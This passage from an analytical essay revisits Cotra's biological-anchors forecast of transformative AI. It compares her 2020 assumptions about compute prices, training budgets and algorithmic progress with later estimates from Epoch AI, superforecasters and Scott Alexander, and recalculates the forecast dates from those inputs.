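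This evidence is hard to turn into a weight. If models were three times as likely to code this well if the lifetime anchor or the short-horizon hypothesis is right than if a more demanding hypothesis is, the combined weight of those two would rise from 25% to 50%. But the ratio of three is invented, and the more demanding hypotheses don't imply how much useful work a model could do before it became transformative. Programming has frequent feedback and plenty of data, so even someone who is sure that science needs long horizons should expect programming to be automated early. The evidence justifies a substantial shift towards the hypotheses that require less compute when forecasting the automation of AI research, and a much smaller shift when forecasting a model that must do everything Cotra had in mind in 2020.

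### What the totals leave out

Reinforcement learning makes total training compute a less reliable way to place models among the hypotheses. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later stages. New methods of training models to reason then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million afterwards can get the same result by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million afterwards. The saving depends on the benchmark.

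Compute for the later stages of training then grew quickly. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, after which further growth would require as much compute as scaling up the whole run.

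Compute used for reinforcement learning also bears on a different hypothesis from compute used for pre-training. Pre-training has an H of less than a second. A model that works on a program for a subjective hour before it learns whether the tests pass has an H of up to 3,600 seconds, which is in the medium range. Two runs of 5e26 FLOP could therefore look identical in the conversion table even if one was almost entirely short-horizon training and the other used half its compute for medium-horizon training. If the second run produced TAI, its total compute would support the lifetime anchor even though its training method resembled the medium-horizon hypothesis.

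It is also unclear which training runs belong in the total. The research firm SemiAnalysis says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. A count for GPT-5 should presumably include the compute used to train GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had already trained it. A large model can also generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that trained the larger.

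Experiments raise a similar problem because R includes only the compute used in the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final run was smaller. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Run-time compute, which R leaves out, raises the benchmark scores of reasoning models without further training. Epoch AI therefore doesn't infer the training compute of o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from their scores, and gives no figure for it.

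Running many copies together has a similar effect. Latent Space often ran 20 to 50 Astra agents in parallel under one main agent. Astra's size is not public, but 50 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B would together perform about 2e14 FLOP per subjective second, a fifth of Cotra's estimate for the human brain. If a group of agents like that automated AI research, its training compute would put R near the bottom of her distribution, but the computation it used while working would be much closer to a human brain's than to a mouse brain's.

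## Which inputs made the forecast late

TAI has not arrived, so Cotra's median of about 2050 is late only compared with other forecasts. Some forecasters still expect TAI near 2050 or well after. Ege Erdil's 2023 median for automating remote work, for example, was 40 years away. Opinion also changes quickly. 80,000 Hours describes a period of scepticism about short timelines in 2025, but says that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI).

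If TAI arrives around 2030, Cotra's median was about twenty years too late. The error could come from her weights or from the other half of the model, which covers prices, budgets and algorithms.

### Prices and budgets up to 2025

Cotra forecasts prices and budgets in Part 4 of her report, and Hadshar (2023) sets out the main figures in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra's forecast is that the largest training run will cost $1 billion in 2025. Budgets will then double every 2.5 years until they reach 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, and after that they will grow with that GDP at 3% a year.

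| Input | Cotra's 2020 figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 | About 1e18 for Grok 4 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | About 1.8 years, from AlphaStar to Grok 4 |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $490 million for Grok 4 |
| Time for the largest budget to double | 2.5 years, from 2025 | About 8 months, from AlphaStar to Grok 4 |
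| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | About 8 months for language models up to 2023 |

Her forecasts for budget and compute per dollar imply 4e26 FLOP for the largest training run of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 for Grok 4. The match is partly luck, because the budget was half what she expected and a dollar bought 2.5 times as much compute. If Grok 4 used only 1e26 or 2e26 FLOP, as its chip hours suggest, her forecast was a few times too high. Either way, underestimating physical compute in 2025 can't explain why her dates look late.

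Her 2022 correction to prices made this match worse. She raised the 2025 figure to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar because newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. $1 billion would then buy 3.8e27 FLOP, nearly eight times Grok 4's total. She also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025.

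The long-run forecast of compute prices was more contentious. Prices had halved every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but only every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. Cotra chose a halving time of 2.5 years because the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through changes in hardware type. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that the slower trend will continue, and gives an 80% chance that her hardware milestones are too optimistic. One reader replied that AI training might get cheaper faster than computing in general, because of specialised chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic. Grok 4's cost fits that reply, though if its training used 2e26 FLOP instead of 5e26, the halving time since AlphaStar would be three years.

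Another reader pointed out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. On those trends, by about 2080 a single year's factories would cost more than the whole world produces in a year. This is a reason to doubt the forecast's figures for the end of the century, but it matters little for those around 2030.

### Alexander's diagnosis

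In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his February 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. He draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's compute-centric model with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by 3.6x a year, but it grew by 10.7x. Alexander finds that they were close on budgets and prices but left out changes in the length of training runs. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was 200%.

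Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 leaves about 2.8x a year for physical compute, compared with 3.6x in Epoch AI's data. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for about three quarters of the shortfall and physical compute for the rest.

That split describes the years up to 2025. For later years, Cotra assumes that budgets grow and prices improve by only 1.32x a year each, so physical compute grows by about 1.7x a year. If the recent 3.6x annual growth continued, her underestimate of budget growth would become nearly as large an error as her underestimate of algorithmic progress. Spending has not yet slowed to her rate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But that figure covers all of OpenAI's computing, and spending on its largest training run could grow more slowly.

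Alexander adds that Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it. Crox also lowered the compute requirement, so this result makes the growth inputs look more decisive than they were. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and on that basis he cut the compute needed for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, in 2022 terms. The new growth figures alone moved Davidson's date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, so the requirement mattered at least as much as growth in that model.

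Alexander thinks most of Cotra's framework held up. Progress did come from building enormous data centres, and researchers could measure improvements in methods as a multiple of compute. He also thinks her anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. He acknowledges that this last judgement is subjective, and nobody can yet check the part about how far AI has to go.

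Some critics noticed early that the forecast of algorithmic progress was weak. The blogger nostalgebraist mainly objected that the overall forecast depended on Moore's law continuing, but added that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent the least time on it. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Cotra's 2022 update did not fix the problem directly. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten counted about five changes in it that shortened her timelines, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

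### The tournament forecasters' inputs

Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament moved several of Cotra's inputs in the other direction. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to make forecasts on questions about catastrophic risks. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting. Hadshar and the institute put the answers that corresponded to Cotra's inputs into her model and kept her distribution over the 2020 compute requirement.

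The median superforecaster expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and budgets to double only every 8.4 years after that. They expected a dollar to buy 7e17 FLOP in 2024, more than Cotra's 2020 figure for 2025 but well below her 2022 revision. They expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. They also expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, with compute requirements halving every 1.6 years.

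| Inputs to Cotra's model | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guesses | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the median moves by forty years or more. Budget growth made the largest difference.

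Some of these inputs were wrong by July 2023. By Epoch AI's estimates, one training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected any to cost by the end of 2024. Compute was also cheaper than either they or Cotra, in her 2022 revision, had predicted. (Grok 4's 1e18 FLOP per dollar is below the revision's prediction, but it reflects the cost of a complete run, in which chips work well below their peak speed.) Cotra's $1 billion budget looked more than ten times too high in 2023. By 2025 it was too high by a factor of two, while the superforecasters' budget, extended by a year, was about 13 times too low.

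Hadshar gives several reasons why the questions weren't quite comparable. The superforecasters predicted the retail price of chips, for example, while Cotra allowed for bulk discounts and for improvements specific to machine learning. Many superforecasters estimated current spending and added a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra asked what a company would pay for a transformative model and worked backwards. Cotra's method did much better over the first three years.

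The superforecasters themselves were more doubtful than the median of 2090 suggests. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. Most of their doubt must therefore be about something other than prices and budgets, such as her compute requirement or the assumption that an affordable model would soon transform the economy.

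### The same weights with observed growth

A rough calculation can separate the effect of each growth input. It asks when the largest training run would reach 1e31 FLOP in 2020 terms, the short-horizon median, and 3e34, the medium-horizon median. By the approximation used for the 2022 weights, about 15% of Cotra's probability lies below the first level and 46% below the second. The calculation assumes the following:

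- The largest run of 2025 used 5e26 FLOP and cost $500 million.
- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed.
- "Observed" physical compute grows by 3.6x a year. With her price trend, that means budgets grow by about 2.7x a year, counting longer runs as larger budgets. From AlphaStar to Grok 4, they grew by 2.8x.
- No training run costs more than 1% of US GDP, taken as $300 billion in 2025 and growing by 3% a year.
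- "Observed" algorithms improve by 3x a year from 2020. Epoch AI think the gain is several times a year and possibly ten or more.
- Cotra's algorithms halve the requirement every three years for the first level and every two for the second. Her caps are 100x and 1,000x, and progress runs at full speed until it reaches them.

With both observed rates and no caps, effective compute starts at 5e26 × 3⁵, or 1.2e29 FLOP, and grows 10.8x a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The first level is 1.9 OOMs above that starting point and the second is 5.4, so reaching them takes about 1.9 and 5.2 years.

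| Algorithmic progress | Budget growth | 1e31 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP | Cost of the run that reaches 3e34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates and caps | Cotra's | 2036 | 2045 | $120 billion |
| Cotra's rates and caps | Observed | 2031 | 2040 | $470 billion |
| 3x a year with Cotra's caps | Cotra's | 2035 | 2045 | $120 billion |
| 3x a year with Cotra's caps | Observed | 2029 | 2040 | $470 billion |
| 3x a year without caps | Cotra's | 2028 | 2033 | $4 billion |
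| 3x a year without caps | Observed | 2027 | 2030 | $94 billion |

The first row is several years earlier than Cotra's own median because her algorithmic gains slow well before they reach the caps, and her budgets grow more slowly as they approach their limit.

As Alexander argues, correcting the assumptions about algorithms makes more difference than correcting those about budgets, but only if the caps are also removed. With the caps in place, the faster rate doesn't change the date for 3e34 FLOP. Algorithms reach their 1,000x cap by 2026 instead of 2040, but developers still can't afford the remaining physical compute until 2045. Removing the caps brings the date forward by 12 years. Cotra's limit on the total gain was therefore at least as important as the rate, although most of the criticism concerns the rate.

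The uncapped rows depend on algorithms improving by about 70,000x between 2020 and 2030, on tasks where nobody has measured progress. If progress on the hardest necessary skill is slower than progress in language modelling, the dates in the later rows are too early.

Budget growth may also slow. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecasts that training compute will grow more slowly in a few years, perhaps by around 2029. If budget growth returned to Cotra's rate in 2029, the last row's date for 3e34 FLOP would be only about six months later, because most of the growth needed to reach it would already have happened. But algorithmic progress might slow at the same time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress. If algorithmic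 progress also fell back to Cotra's medium-horizon rate in 2029, the date would be about 2032.

There is already some sign of a lag. The last row implies a run of about 1.8e27 FLOP in 2026, but the top of the rough range for GPT-6 Astra is 1.4e27. A full year without growth in physical compute would delay both dates by about six months.

Cotra used single values for these inputs, so her forecast gave no weight to faster cases. With 3x a year, no caps and her own budgets, the same arithmetic makes about 35% of her distribution affordable by 2031, compared with 10% in her forecast. If she had given that faster case a one-in-five chance, her total for 2031 would have risen to 15%.

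### What different weights could have done

If Cotra had kept all her growth inputs and changed the weights to reach a median of 2030, she would have had to give nearly three quarters of the weight to the lifetime anchor, instead of the 5% she gave it, and the rest to the short-horizon hypothesis. Under her inputs, between 6e28 and 8e28 FLOP in 2020 terms would be available by 2030 for those two hypotheses, and half the probability would have to fall below that.

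Alexander also thinks the weights hardly matter, since keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He adds that the differences between horizons are small on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. How many years those differences amount to depends on how fast compute grows. Moving from the medium-horizon median to the short-horizon one makes the forecast about three years earlier at the observed rates, but nine years earlier at Cotra's.

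In one of his arguments, he confuses METR's time horizon with the effective horizon that defines Cotra's anchors. He says METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor because models can already do tasks that take people hours. But if a model trained mostly on feedback every few seconds can work for hours, that is evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis.

The estimates behind the weights may have a separate problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, to Cotra's estimate that machines were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. She based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and on the energy efficiency of a 2017 chip. Schneider-Joseph argues that most of these have little to do with the machine learning algorithms of 2020, and would have given much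 the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Alexander found this interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

The objection matters because Cotra subtracts algorithmic progress from a requirement that is supposed to describe 2020. If someone had made the same comparisons in 2000 and reached the same 3e34 FLOP, twenty years of progress at her medium-horizon rate would have cut it to 3e31 by 2020, contradicting her estimate of 3e34 for that year. Her estimate of how much data a network needs does come from recent experiments, so the problem is confined to the allowance for inefficiency. Reducing that allowance enough to make the model ten times smaller would cut the training compute about sixtyfold, which would bring the date forward by less than two years at the observed rates and by roughly five to seven at hers.
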